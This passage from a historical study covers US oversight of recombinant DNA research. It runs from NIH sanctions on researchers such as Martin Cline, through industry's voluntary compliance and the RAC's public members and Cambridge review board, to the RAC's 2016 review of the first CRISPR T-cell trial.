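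Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, fared worse. He had served on the committee that developed the Guidelines, and he openly called the dangers imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund learned through a freedom of information request that the NIH had no memorandum on file for his experiments. The NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They concluded that his laboratory had followed the containment rules throughout, and that he, Harvard and the NIH shared the blame for the missing paperwork. Separately, he had misled Harvard's biosafety committee about why his grants were delayed. The NIH clearly could stop a scientist's work, but in these two cases the consequences for the scientist had little to do with what he had done.

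### Martin Cline's experiments abroad

The NIH imposed its best-known penalties on Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy for beta-thalassemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little of one component of hemoglobin. He took cells from each patient, mixed them with DNA that included a working copy of the gene, irradiated part of the patient's bone marrow to make room, and returned the cells. There is no sign that the treatment helped. Other therapies kept both patients alive for more than a decade afterward.

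Cline had asked UCLA's human subjects committee in May 1979 for permission to try a similar treatment in patients with sickle cell disease. He had avoided review by the university's biosafety committee by promising to cut the DNA into fragments first, so that it would no longer count as recombinant. The human subjects committee had not decided when he left for Israel. It turned him down later that month because it wanted more experiments in mice, and all four outside experts it consulted thought the treatment premature.

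The Israeli hospital's committee asked UCLA and the NIH whether the Guidelines applied to Cline's proposal, and it approved a version without recombinant DNA. In Italy, he got oral permission from the head of one clinical division. He then used intact recombinant DNA in both countries and told the Israeli doctors only after he returned home. He later said the recombinant DNA was more likely to work and added no risk for the patients.

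The Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982), from the federal health department's panel for disputes over grants, explains why American rules applied to Cline's experiments in Jerusalem and Naples. Cline had paid for the experiments with money that UCLA administered, and NIH grants had supported the early stages. UCLA was therefore his sponsor, and he had the same obligations as he would have had on campus. He had broken both the NIH Guidelines and the federal regulations that protect people in research.

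An NIH committee reported on the case in May 1981, and the NIH followed its advice. Cline would need the NIH to accept written proof of approval by UCLA's review board for any new study in people. He would also need advance approval from both the biosafety committee and the NIH for any recombinant DNA research covered by the Guidelines. The officials and reviewers who handled his grants would receive a copy of the report. The NIH also withheld $162,283 that would have continued one of his grants, as an advisory council had recommended.

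That grant was for research on mice. Cline's application, dated June 27, 1980, proposed no experiments on people and no use of recombinant DNA, and he wrote in it that the design of any human treatment would have to wait for the results in mice. About two weeks later, he treated the woman in Israel. In September 1981 he wrote to the NIH to explain himself, and complained that UCLA's committee was slow, prone to leaks and short of expertise. When he later appealed the loss of the grant, the Grant Appeals Board ruled that a faulty process would not excuse what he had done and found the penalties reasonable.

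The board's decision was to withhold money from one of Cline's grants and put conditions on the rest. Later accounts describe a harsher punishment. The Institute of Medicine states that the NIH barred him from funding, and Cook-Deegan states that it terminated several of his grants. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as chief of its hematology and oncology division while it investigated. He later resigned from the post.

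The NIH learned of Cline's gene therapy experiment in Israel through rumors among researchers who studied blood diseases, not through its own monitoring. An NIH scientist heard the rumors, and a bioethicist at the agency telephoned Cline, who denied them. The NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. A funding condition let the agency punish a scientist who depended on its grants, but it had to rely on other people to report violations.

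### Why the bills failed

The NIH could not enforce its Guidelines against a company with no federal grants, because it had no funding to withhold. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy wrote to President Gerald Ford about this gap in July 1976, less than a month after the Guidelines came out. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies. In March 1977 it concluded that no existing law or combination of laws would clearly cover all recombinant DNA research, and it recommended a new law.

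Most people in Washington at the time expected Congress to act. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977, by Talbot's count, and more than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees. Different proposals would have replaced the Guidelines with regulations, extended them to private research, or created a national commission that reduced the role of the NIH and of scientists. None of the bills reached the floor of the House or the Senate.

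Talbot attributes this to disagreement over what the bills should contain. Cook-Deegan lists several other explanations. The RAC was operating and added members who were not scientists. Biologists increasingly agreed that an accident was unlikely to be dangerous, and they learned that bacteria exchange genes in nature. The first successes in cloning useful genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, also lobbied hard against legislation. Fredrickson, the NIH director, wanted to keep the rules flexible and the reviewing local, and he could tell scientists who disliked the RAC that Congress might give them something worse.

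Cook-Deegan suggests the most important factor was faith in scientists' ability to regulate themselves. That faith depended partly on luck, because Congress did not learn until the autumn of 1977 that UCSF researchers had broken the rules. The researchers knew by March, and in his account the head of their department discussed the problem with the NIH's deputy director that month. Cook-Deegan thinks earlier disclosure could have led to a stricter law, though he allows that people might instead have taken a prompt confession as proof that the system worked.

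The government could have tried to apply older statutes to recombinant DNA. In November 1976 two environmental groups petitioned the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to regulate it under a law against the spread of communicable disease, but the department declined. The Environmental Protection Agency had a law on new chemicals but could not decide whether an engineered bacterium counted as one. On December 9, 1977, its administrator told a senator that counting it as one might make every living thing a chemical substance under the law. Two weeks later, the agency announced in the *Federal Register* that the law's definition of a chemical substance did not exclude life forms.

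In May 1979 the RAC voted 9 to 6, with six abstentions, to support mandatory compliance by institutions without NIH funding, including companies. Joseph Califano, then Secretary of the department, chose to keep compliance voluntary.

### What a company submitted

The government had already considered rewarding companies for following the Guidelines. In *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, officials conceded that they could not make a company without federal funding comply. But the Patent and Trademark Office could process recombinant DNA patent applications faster and, in return, ask applicants to certify that they complied in whole or in part.

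The NIH set out its own scheme in January 1980, as Part VI of the Guidelines. It invited companies to set up IBCs like those at universities and to send in the members' names, which the NIH would check against its requirements. The scheme came with no grants, but it gave companies some of what the system offered universities. They could register experiments, ask how a rule applied to them, and request certification of a new combination of bacterium and plasmid.

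The main obstacle to voluntary compliance was companies' need to protect trade secrets. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone could ask for a federal agency's records, and although the law exempted trade secrets, a company could not be sure how the government would apply the exemption. Part VI let it check in advance. The company sent its papers to the department's freedom of information officer, who judged informally whether the government would have to release them if asked. If so, the officer returned them, and the company could then decide what to submit to the NIH. The NIH also consulted applicants about the wording of public notices, and the RAC discussed these applications in closed session.

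Part VI mattered most when a company was ready to manufacture a product. The Guidelines prohibited growing more than 10 liters of a recombinant culture unless researchers had rigorously characterized the DNA and established that it contained no harmful sequences. The NIH decided whether an application met that standard. A drug manufacturer would need far more than 10 liters, so any company that followed the rules had to ask permission before starting production and again before each increase in scale. Many in industry considered the later approvals a needless burden.

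The RAC began reviewing these applications in September 1979, before Part VI took effect. At first, it asked companies to describe their laboratory practices and containment equipment. In April 1980 the NIH published recommendations for large-scale work, including a biological safety officer at each company and health checks for workers wherever P3 containment applied. That September, the RAC stopped asking for details of the equipment. A company only had to name the containment level it would use, and its own IBC would judge whether the plant met the standard. The RAC continued to check the DNA, the absence of harmful sequences and the choice of containment level.

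### Insulin as a test

Human insulin was the first health care product made with recombinant DNA to reach the market. Genentech, a California company that Boyer had co-founded, developed the bacteria with academic partners, and Eli Lilly grew them on an industrial scale. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), a *Science* article by Johnson, a senior scientist at Lilly, reports that the project started before the government had guidelines for large-scale work. The 1976 rules also did not apply to the project because it was privately funded.

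Nobody knew whether growing the bacteria in large tanks would be more dangerous than growing them in flasks. The NIH held a workshop on making insulin and growth hormone in *E. coli* K-12, and most participants concluded that the risks were minimal. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, agreed, but it also testified that it did not know whether risks would grow or change in the move from laboratory to factory, or whether the proposed equipment would protect workers well enough. Its staff visited several manufacturers to find out.

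The NIH, on the RAC's recommendation, approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone, interferon and somatostatin, a hormone that limits the release of other hormones. According to a history by the FDA, Lilly's bacterial strain had such specific nutritional needs that it could not have survived outside the laboratory, which provided some reassurance. This was the biological containment that scientists at Asilomar had imagined, now applied to factory production.

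The FDA had legal authority over the insulin itself. It required companies to submit a new drug application for any medicine made with recombinant DNA, even if the molecule was identical to one already on sale. Its scientists worked with Lilly's on fermentation and possible contamination. However, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the FDA probably could not use its manufacturing rules to protect workers or the environment, because the underlying law was meant to protect patients and other consumers. Lilly had to satisfy the FDA that its insulin was safe to inject, but it submitted its plans for growing the bacteria to the NIH voluntarily.

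### Why companies complied

Companies could see that Congress might revive the bills. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that in other industries, careless behavior by a few firms had often led to federal laws that bound every firm. Every biotechnology company therefore had an interest in the others' good conduct. That interest was strongest among companies that had been through 1977, when legislation seemed inevitable, and the agency worried that newer companies would be more likely to take shortcuts.

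Lawsuits were another concern. If an engineered organism injured someone, a court deciding whether the company had been negligent would almost certainly start with the Guidelines. A company that had ignored them would probably lose, provided the victim could prove that its organism was responsible. Compliance did not guarantee a successful defense, because courts had sometimes found a whole industry's usual practice too lax. The threat of a lawsuit was limited, however, because tracing an infection to a particular microbe and laboratory could be close to impossible, although an engineered organism might be unusual enough to identify its maker.

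Some state and local governments required companies to follow the Guidelines. In February 1977, on the advice of a citizens' board, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the Guidelines with some additions. Berkeley, California, expressly required private researchers to conform. Princeton, New Jersey; Amherst and Waltham, Massachusetts; Emeryville, California; and the states of New York and Maryland also made the Guidelines mandatory. These governments mostly borrowed the NIH's text, although opponents of local rules had warned of a confusing patchwork. The text therefore had the force of law in several of the places where biologists worked. Few other governments followed, and by 1981 hardly any state or city was considering a new law.

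Reputation is harder to document as a motive for compliance, but the NIH's approval clearly had some value to a company selling an unfamiliar kind of medicine. Johnson's article describes the steps Lilly took to win acceptance for large-scale work. Some RAC members worried that the public would see their reviews as a stamp of approval that they had neither the authority nor the ability to give, and they discussed this at a meeting in June 1980.

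Finally, compliance was fairly cheap. Drug companies already took similar measures to keep their products free of contamination, and because the debate came before most of the investment, they could build containment into new plants rather than add it later. Still, some companies accepted delays while they built better containment facilities. These delays are some of the best evidence that the voluntary rules changed what companies did, since a company that only wanted to appear compliant would have had little reason to wait.

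### The case against a scheme without penalties

Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She thought the committee was endorsing companies' plans with no power over what the companies did next, so the public got neither real regulation nor the benefits of doing without it.

Several features of the scheme support her. The RAC reviewed industrial applications for more than a year without a fermentation expert among its members, until one joined in January 1981. In March 1980, its members were unsure which safety regulations already covered ordinary fermentation plants. Some members who objected to closed sessions stayed away from them, so companies faced a smaller and less varied group than universities did. The NIH made some early approvals conditional on a right to inspect, and carried out at least one inspection. Under the procedures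 of September 1980, RAC members could visit a plant only to gather information, and could not impose a penalty if they found a violation.

Trade secret protection created another weakness, because a company could withhold information it considered secret even if the department disagreed. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example of why disclosure mattered, though it does not say whether the applicant was a company. One proposal to the RAC failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin, and the committee turned it down only because one member happened to know the species.

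The NIH was also an awkward choice to run the scheme. Its mission was to promote biomedical research, and in June 1980 its director said publicly that it must avoid becoming a regulator. Several RAC members agreed and saw themselves as filling in until the regulatory agencies were ready.

Talbot reports that 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees with the NIH by mid-1983. He does not estimate how many companies were using recombinant DNA, so 51 could be nearly all of them or only a minority. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no company that had failed to comply. It knew of three violations in all, none of which had endangered health or the environment. Cook-Deegan later counted two, one at UCSF and one by Cline, because he regarded the Harvard case as a paperwork problem.

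The known cases came from universities, where the rules were binding, but this does not show that companies behaved better. A journalist exposed the breach at UCSF, a freedom of information request turned up the missing memorandum at Harvard, and rumors among scientists drew attention to Cline. In another case, which the NIH was still investigating in 1981, the researcher's graduate students seem to have been the first to ask questions. Fewer such people were watching companies, and the voluntary scheme protected companies' privacy, so a company could have broken the rules in 1980 without anyone outside it finding out.

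The absence of any known accident is only slightly more informative, because careless companies would also have had a clean record if the organisms were as harmless as most biologists had come to believe. The evidence supports only the more modest claim that dozens of companies identified themselves to the NIH, and that several of the most important ones described their production plans to outside experts before scaling up, although no law then required either.

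### Private sponsors of gene therapy

The voluntary scheme continued after the worries that had produced it faded. In February 1991 the agenda of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) still included a revision of the containment rules for large-scale work, along with a proposal to put marker genes into the bone marrow of children with leukemia. The Guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994) had separate sections on compliance and voluntary compliance. By then, companies were more likely to deal with the RAC about clinical trials than about fermentation.

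A company testing a gene therapy needed patients and doctors to treat them, and it usually found both at a university hospital. Most such hospitals took NIH money for recombinant DNA research, and the conditions of that funding also covered the company's trial. The trial therefore had to go to the RAC, even though the company itself had no obligation to the NIH. The Institute of Medicine cites this as part of the reason private institutions often submitted their protocols voluntarily. An NIH official told the institute in 2013 that the RAC saw nearly all gene transfer protocols at the initial stage.

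Compliance was less voluntary for these sponsors than for the insulin makers. Eli Lilly could have built its fermentation plant without asking the NIH. A gene therapy company could have avoided the RAC only by running its trial entirely at institutions without NIH funding for recombinant DNA research, which would have ruled out many of the hospitals best equipped to carry it out. The funding condition that already bound universities in 1980 brought more private research under NIH oversight than the agency could show for its scheme of that year.

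## Public members

The government appointed public members to the RAC to bring a view from outside the research field. One was Patricia King, the lawyer who attacked the voluntary scheme for companies. The RAC had no public members when it first met in 1975 and gained several at the end of 1978. Supporters believed that these members made the committee's decisions more legitimate, but some scientists doubted that the public members could understand what they were deciding.

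### Public members and similar roles

The RAC's public members were usually professionals. The Institute of Medicine mentions ethicists, theologians and university presidents. The role therefore overlaps with several others that the same person could fill.

Professional ethicists are experts in moral reasoning and need not claim to know what the public wants, but they can also serve as public members. LeRoy Walters, of Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute of Ethics, filled both roles during his three terms on the RAC. Public members have no particular group to speak for, unlike patient representatives, who speak for people with a disease. Those people may benefit from the research and may accept risks that a laboratory's neighbors would refuse.

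Unlike elected officials, public members do not represent voters who can remove them. This was true even of Ray Thornton, a former congressman who chaired the RAC in the early 1980s.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) must have at least two members who represent the local community and are not affiliated with the institution. They can have a scientific background, so a retired microbiologist who lives nearby could serve. Two members hold 40 percent of the seats on the smallest IBC allowed, which has five, but the minimum stays at two however large the committee grows. IBCs generally meet in private, so outsiders have little chance to see what these members contribute.

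They may also find it harder than a national committee's members to get a second opinion. NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (1990) include a report by RAC member Ronald Atlas on a public hearing in New York. Atlas said that when an IBC considered human gene therapy, the researcher proposing the trial was often the only local expert.

### How the membership changed

The first RAC had 12 members, including its chairman, all researchers in biology or medicine. For advice on law and ethics, the NIH relied on the separate panel that reviewed the draft Guidelines in February 1976. Yi reports that Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the RAC, told the NIH in 1976 that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the rules, and suggested that it consult civic groups as well as scientists.

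On September 15, 1978, during the long revision of the Guidelines, Peter Libassi, the general counsel of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, chaired a public hearing on the proposed text. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the department then decided to add nonscientists to the RAC so that one committee could handle both technical and policy questions. It also transferred the power to appoint members from the NIH director to the Secretary, Joseph Califano.

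Accounts differ on how hard Califano pushed to enlarge the RAC. The National Library of Medicine states that he ordered it, while Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, describes "gentle prodding". The transfer of the appointments to Califano's own office suggests stronger pressure than Walters describes. On December 29, 1978, the RAC gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. Paul Berg and other scientists protested that laypeople would not understand the issues.

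The Institute of Medicine also reports that Fredrickson proposed giving nonscientists one-third of the seats. This proposal fits the RAC's reorganization in 1978 much better than its founding in 1974, the date the Institute gives. Fredrickson was not yet NIH director in 1974, and by his own account he had barely heard of the enzymes that cut DNA when the subject reached him in the autumn of 1975. The first committee had no nonscientists.

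It is less certain whether the RAC ever reached one-third. In its May 1979 vote on making the Guidelines mandatory for companies, 21 members voted or abstained. Six non-biologists would have been 29 percent of that group, just short of the target. Walters remembers the committee becoming "increasingly interdisciplinary" even before 1979, so an earlier appointee or two might have closed the gap. But some of the six may have been scientists in other fields. The RAC had 25 appointed members by the time of NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), and would have needed nine nonscientists to reach one-third.

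| Date | Body | Size | Members from outside the research field | Who appointed members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | First RAC | 12 | None | NIH director |
| December 1978 | Enlarged RAC | At least 21 | Six non-biologists among the 14 new members | Secretary of the department |
| October 1984 | RAC working group on gene therapy | 15 | Three ethicists, three lawyers and two policy experts | NIH director |
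| 2005 and 2011 | RAC, under its charters | Up to 21 | At least four | NIH director |
| September 2025 | NExTRAC, under its charter | Up to 25 | "As needed" | NIH director |

Later charters set the minimum for public members well below a third. The 2011 charter required a majority of scientists and at least four members out of 21, or 19 percent, who knew about fields such as ethics, law, public attitudes, public health or laboratory safety. A laboratory safety officer and three public health physicians would have met that requirement, so the NIH could have complied without appointing anyone most people would call a layperson.

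The final charter set no minimum share of public members. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* includes this charter, filed on September 24, 2025, and a list of 14 members. The charter allowed the committee to include people from ethics, law and similar fields "as needed". Two of the listed members had law degrees, one was a political scientist, one directed a center for public learning at a science museum, and one chaired the board of an Alaskan health organization. These five made up 36 percent of the committee, so NExTRAC arguably reached the one-third share just as the NIH stopped guaranteeing any share. The looser wording could have affected later appointments, but the committee held its last meeting five days after the NIH filed the charter.

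### What public members changed

The best-documented example of their influence dates from April 1, 1985, when a RAC working group chaired by Walters was finishing its guidance for researchers who wanted to try gene therapy. The group had not yet decided whether to take a formal position on germline changes, which a patient's children would inherit. Over lunch, three members wrote a short statement that the RAC would not "at present" consider proposals for such changes. The three were Susan Gottesman, a scientist; James Childress, an ethicist; and Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken at Asilomar.

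*Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, which Walters wrote with two colleagues, traces the history of the statement from that lunch onward. W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist, made the statement slightly more cautious the same afternoon. The draft had said the RAC would "review and approve" other gene therapy proposals that satisfied the guidance, and he changed this to "consider for approval". The full RAC adopted a longer version in May. In 2015 the NIH director, Francis Collins, cited the policy as one of his three reasons for opposing germline editing, and it lasted until April 2019.

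Childress, an ethicist, and Capron, a lawyer, therefore helped write a policy that lasted 34 years. The policy probably did not go against the scientists' wishes, since the working group had already limited its guidance to changes that children would not inherit. Robert Murray, a physician who served with them, said in 1990 that the group had made the statement because of strong opposition from people who feared eugenics.

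Public members also influenced the RAC as chairs. In 1980 and 1981, some scientists wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary, and several organizers of the Asilomar conference supported them. Thornton and Fredrickson chose to relax the rules further but keep the committee. The next chair, a California lawyer named Robert Mitchell, led the RAC while it decided whether to review gene therapy trials. Thornton's influence is hard to separate from Fredrickson's, but two people from outside science chaired the committee during years when it might easily have disappeared. Scientists and physicians also held the post. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *RAC Roster September 2012* (2012) lists a cancer surgeon, Yuman Fong, as chair.

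Votes provide weaker evidence of the public members' influence. The RAC backed mandatory compliance in May 1979 by three votes. Six non-biologists had joined five months earlier and could have decided the result, but the tally does not show whether they did.

In October 1988 the RAC split over the first proposal to put a foreign gene into patients in an approved trial. According to *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the investigators, NIH director James Wyngaarden refused to act without a unanimous decision. This let any small minority of members, scientists or not, hold up a trial. The investigator found the demand strange because he could almost never get unanimous agreement on a contentious issue even within his own research group. After the investigators supplied more data, the RAC approved the trial in December by 13 to 0, with one abstention.

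Public members did not always side with public interest groups. At the meeting of October 16, 1990, Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund opposed new guidance on growing recombinant organisms in large quantities. She argued that it would create a way around rules that the Environmental Protection Agency was still writing, and that some of its safety provisions were too vague. The committee voted 20 to 0 to accept the guidance, subject to a final check of its wording. Childress was among the members present, and may have found her argument unconvincing.

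Walters wrote in 2000 that after the enlargement, people came to see the RAC as broadly representative of public opinion on recombinant DNA, and he considered the early RAC an excellent model for introducing other new technologies. He had spent years on the committee and was writing in the memoir of the NIH director it had advised. King's attack did not end the voluntary scheme, but it showed that at least one public member was willing to challenge the RAC's own role.

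### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried a different method. On June 23, 1976, the day the NIH issued its Guidelines, the city council held a hearing on recombinant DNA research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci and other councilors questioned several biologists, including Maxine Singer, Mark Ptashne, Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King. *A Controversy On Tape* describes some of the questions as provocative and quotes a description of Vellucci's "flair for the dramatic". James Watson and Berg wrote to the mayor because they feared he would ban the research altogether.

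After a second hearing on July 7, the council imposed a six-month moratorium. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to assess the local risks and recommend what the city should do. The city manager appointed nine members, all representing the city's residents, including Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science who later served on the RAC. The board met for five months and cross-examined experts for and against the research.

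On the board's advice, the city passed an ordinance that let the research continue under the NIH Guidelines, with some additions. The board's nine members, all residents, had begun their review under a moratorium and heard the strongest critics the city could find, but they reached roughly the same conclusion as the NIH.

The exercise was still useful because the board's advice led to a local law covering people the NIH could not reach, and residents had reason to trust a conclusion that their own representatives had tested. It also gave evidence against Watson and Berg's fear of what would happen if nonscientists had control. Later that year, opponents of local rules still had allies in Washington. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (1977), Fredrickson said that a committee of federal agencies had considered Cambridge's recommendations for city regulation. But the committee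 wanted a national law that would override state and local ones. Congress never passed it, so the city's ordinance survived.

The board and the RAC differed most in the role of the scientists. On the RAC, scientists explained the facts to the public members and also held most of the votes. In Cambridge, scientists were witnesses, so board members could compare their answers and then decide without any of them in the room. The board also disbanded after answering a single question, whereas RAC members handled a steady flow of technical amendments, most of which would have interested few people outside the field.

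### Why include laypeople at all?

Some supporters of lay membership argue that, in fairness, the people who bear the risk are entitled to take part in the decision, even if they would decide exactly as the scientists would. An accident in a laboratory could harm its neighbors, who would receive little of the credit for a discovery made there. Biologists can estimate how likely an accident is, but they have no special expertise in how much risk other people should have to accept. Researchers' careers also depend on the decision, as Curtiss argued in 1976.

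Others argue that oversight cannot work without public acceptance. Of the advice given at the 1976 hearing, Fredrickson remembered Judge David Bazelon's most clearly. Bazelon said of the policy, "If the public doesn't accept it, it just isn't worth a God-dam." NIH also wrote that year that scientists needed the public's confidence that their goals respected ethical, legal and social values.

Some evidence suggests that public members helped with acceptance. The RAC held seven regional hearings on its future in 1990, and Atlas reported that people at the Boston hearing emphasized that public involvement gave the committee's actions credibility. Only two commenters, the FDA and the University of California, suggested phasing out the Guidelines. But most of those who came were administrators, safety officers, IBC members and people from industry or professional organizations, although members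 of the public also commented. A RAC member who attended the Houston hearing took the low turnout as a sign that the committee was doing its job, but it could equally mean that few people in Houston had heard of the committee.

### Objections and replies

From 1978 the Secretary appointed the public members, and minutes show that this was still so in 1990. This put some distance between the committee and the NIH, although the NIH was part of the Secretary's department. By 2005 the charter had returned the choice to the NIH director. Critics can object that this let the agency that funded the research choose the public members. Members received $200 for each meeting day, according to NIH, an amount unlikely to buy their loyalty. The greater danger was that a director could avoid appointing likely critics.

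Walters replied that Fredrickson, as director, had left the RAC completely independent. That independence depended on one official's character, and Walters did not think it was enough for the future. In 2000 he saw good theoretical reasons to separate oversight from funding and have such committees report to a Cabinet secretary or an independent agency. By 2021 he and his coauthors were calling the RAC's position inside a funding agency a historical anomaly. For germline editing, they proposed a bioethics commission with its own funding from Congress, whose members the president would choose. The Secretary would have to respond to its reports within 180 days. Such a commission would be independent of the NIH but more exposed to electoral politics.

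Public members were also outnumbered. They had four votes on a committee of 21, so they needed seven scientists to join them for a majority. This matters less when the scientists disagree among themselves, as they often did in the early years, because a small group can then decide the result. It also matters less when a committee works by drafting and discussion, as it did for the lunchtime statement of 1985. But on a question that united researchers against everyone else, four public members could only dissent, even though an outside view would be most useful on such questions.

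Berg objected that laypeople depend on experts for their facts. The proposal with an undisclosed neurotoxin risk partly supports him, because only one RAC member caught the omission, and a lawyer or a theologian would probably have missed it.

Most of the biologists had missed it too, and they could make larger mistakes. Fredrickson later wrote that the molecular biologists who drafted the 1976 Guidelines had lacked advice from experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Everyone on the RAC was a layperson on some of the questions before it. The Cambridge board's experience also suggests that people without training in biology can reach a defensible decision if they have several months and can question experts who disagree. Public members of the RAC sat with the same experts at every meeting, so they could ask questions more easily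 but may have been less inclined to doubt the answers.

A more cynical objection is that the NIH used public members to protect itself from criticism. Fredrickson lent this some support when he wrote that the 1978 review had left even "the most fervent dissident" unable to complain of a lack of public consultation. But government officials naturally want fewer complaints, and this does not make the consultation a sham. Nor was giving the public a few seats enough to satisfy the NIH's opponents. In January 1989, after the RAC had approved the first gene transfer trial, the activist Jeremy Rifkin came to its meeting and announced a lawsuit over what he considered an inadequate review. Many people with disabilities came to support him. He warned that genetic engineering would eventually be used on disabled people, minorities and workers. The NIH settled the suit, and the investigators treated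 their first patient that May, several months later than planned.

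## Open meetings and the public record

Jeremy Rifkin could announce his lawsuit at a RAC meeting in 1989 because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 gave him the right to attend. The Act covers the public's ability to watch a committee's meetings, speak at them, and look up afterward what the committee did, but it does not protect all three equally. The other bodies that reviewed gene therapy trials offered much less public access.

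### What the 1972 Act required

The public's strongest right under the Federal Advisory Committee Act is to watch meetings. Advisory committees must hold open meetings and announce them, normally at least 15 days ahead. The notice for the RAC's June 21, 2016, meeting appeared in the Federal Register on May 27. The notice for the December meeting that year limited attendance to the space available. The NIH also webcast the meetings, which the Act did not require.

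The public's right to speak is weaker. Members of the public may appear before a committee or send it written statements, but the agency can set reasonable rules, such as a time limit for each speaker. The RAC regularly included public comment in its reviews. In NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2007), public comments on a protocol come after the members' discussion and before their motion, so a speaker might still affect the vote.

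A federal advisory committee must keep detailed minutes and let the public inspect its documents, except for material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1998) comes with a list of gene transfer protocols, the amendments to them, and reports of patients who had been harmed or fallen ill.

The head of an agency can close all or part of a meeting by giving a legal reason in writing. Two common reasons are to protect trade secrets and to avoid a clearly unwarranted invasion of someone's privacy. The NIH uses such reasons to close the panels that judge grant applications, and one notice (NIH, 2016) cites privacy. The RAC met in closed session to discuss companies' production plans in the early 1980s, but it discussed clinical trials in public. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1995), for example,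 records a two-day meeting that was open on both days.

### The path of a protocol in 2013

The Institute of Medicine described the review process as it worked in 2013. An investigator sent the protocol to the Office of Biotechnology Activities, the NIH office that ran the RAC, along with answers to the questions in Appendix M of the Guidelines. These questions had grown out of the working group's 1985 guidance and covered both science and ethics.

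The office sent a summary to the RAC's members, who reviewed it individually. They could ask for more information or suggest changes to the study design or the consent form. Each member also advised whether the protocol needed public discussion, for instance because it used a new vector (the virus or other vehicle that carries the gene) or treated a new condition. Under the Guidelines, three recommendations for public discussion were enough for the office to call a public review, but in practice it looked for five. Another federal agency or the NIH director could also prompt a review.

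Investigators learned within 15 days of submitting a protocol whether RAC members had chosen it for public discussion, and they received all the members' comments either way. By 2012, the RAC was discussing only about one in five protocols in public.

If RAC members chose a protocol for discussion at a meeting, the NIH posted it online. The members, sometimes joined by a specialist recruited for the review, sent the investigator written questions, and the investigator had to answer in writing before the meeting. The RAC met four times a year, so an investigator who had just missed a meeting could wait almost three months for the next. At the meeting, the investigator gave a presentation of 15 to 20 minutes and took questions, often with colleagues there to help.

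At the end of the review, the NIH sent letters summarizing the RAC's findings to the investigator and to the IRBs and IBCs at the institutions where the trial would take place. None of them had to follow the advice, so the RAC's influence came largely from informing the bodies that could stop a trial. The local committees often relied on the letters. An IRB might learn, for example, that the consent form played down a risk. The FDA had a representative on the RAC and took its reviews into account when deciding whether a trial could begin.

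### The CRISPR trial of 2016

CRISPR-Cas9 is a gene-editing tool that uses a strand of RNA to guide an enzyme, Cas9, to cut a cell's DNA at a chosen place. In June 2016, University of Pennsylvania researchers brought the RAC a plan to use it on T cells, a type of immune cell, from people with advanced cancer.

In *CRISPR-engineered T cells in patients with refractory cancer*, Stadtmauer, Fraietta and colleagues describe removing T cells from each patient and using CRISPR to disable three genes. Two of these make the cell's natural receptor, and the third makes PD-1, a protein that can restrain the cell's attack on a tumor. The researchers then used a virus to add a gene for a new receptor, which recognizes a protein found in some cancers, and returned the cells to the patient.

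Three months earlier, the NIH (2016) had changed the criteria for choosing protocols so that only exceptional cases would be discussed publicly. In a post announcing the meeting, the NIH (2016) called the Penn trial "just such an exceptional case" and invited readers to attend or watch online.

The committee's members had few objections to the science. Paula Cannon, of the University of Southern California, had asked how the researchers would detect cuts in the wrong genes. She said they had answered her questions about safety (Begley, 2016, *Federal panel approves first use of CRISPR gene editing in humans*).

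Committee members spent more effort on Penn's financial interests. Carl June, the trial's scientific adviser, was an inventor of the technology. *Federal Oversight Group Has Complaints But Says Yes To CRISPR Trial* (Lash, 2016) reports that a review document released before the meeting called his interest "significant" and noted that Penn had neither given details nor proposed a way to resolve the conflict. Lainie Ross, a pediatrician and ethicist, thought Penn's deep involvement in the trial would make matters worse. She and others were thinking of Jesse Gelsinger, who died at 18 in a 1999 Penn gene therapy trial whose lead investigator also had a financial stake.

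MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and the University of California, San Francisco, were also due to take part and, in the plan Begley describes, would treat 12 of the 15 patients. Several members wanted Penn to make the cells and leave recruitment and treatment entirely to the other two hospitals. When a member asked whether they had conflicts of interest too, June said he knew of none, but "that hasn't been pressure tested yet."

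The consent form also drew criticism. Mildred Cho, a Stanford bioethicist, said it did not make clear that the treatment was irreversible. Lash reports that the committee also recommended telling patients that a first safety trial was unlikely to help them and that nobody had used CRISPR in a human therapy before. The form's wording also suggested that two companies had financial ties to the study, which June denied. Laurie Zoloth, another bioethicist, asked whether the cost of tests would exclude poor patients. OncLive's *First-in-Human CRISPR Immunotherapy Would Target PD-1* reports that several members wanted participants fully reimbursed for tests and housing.

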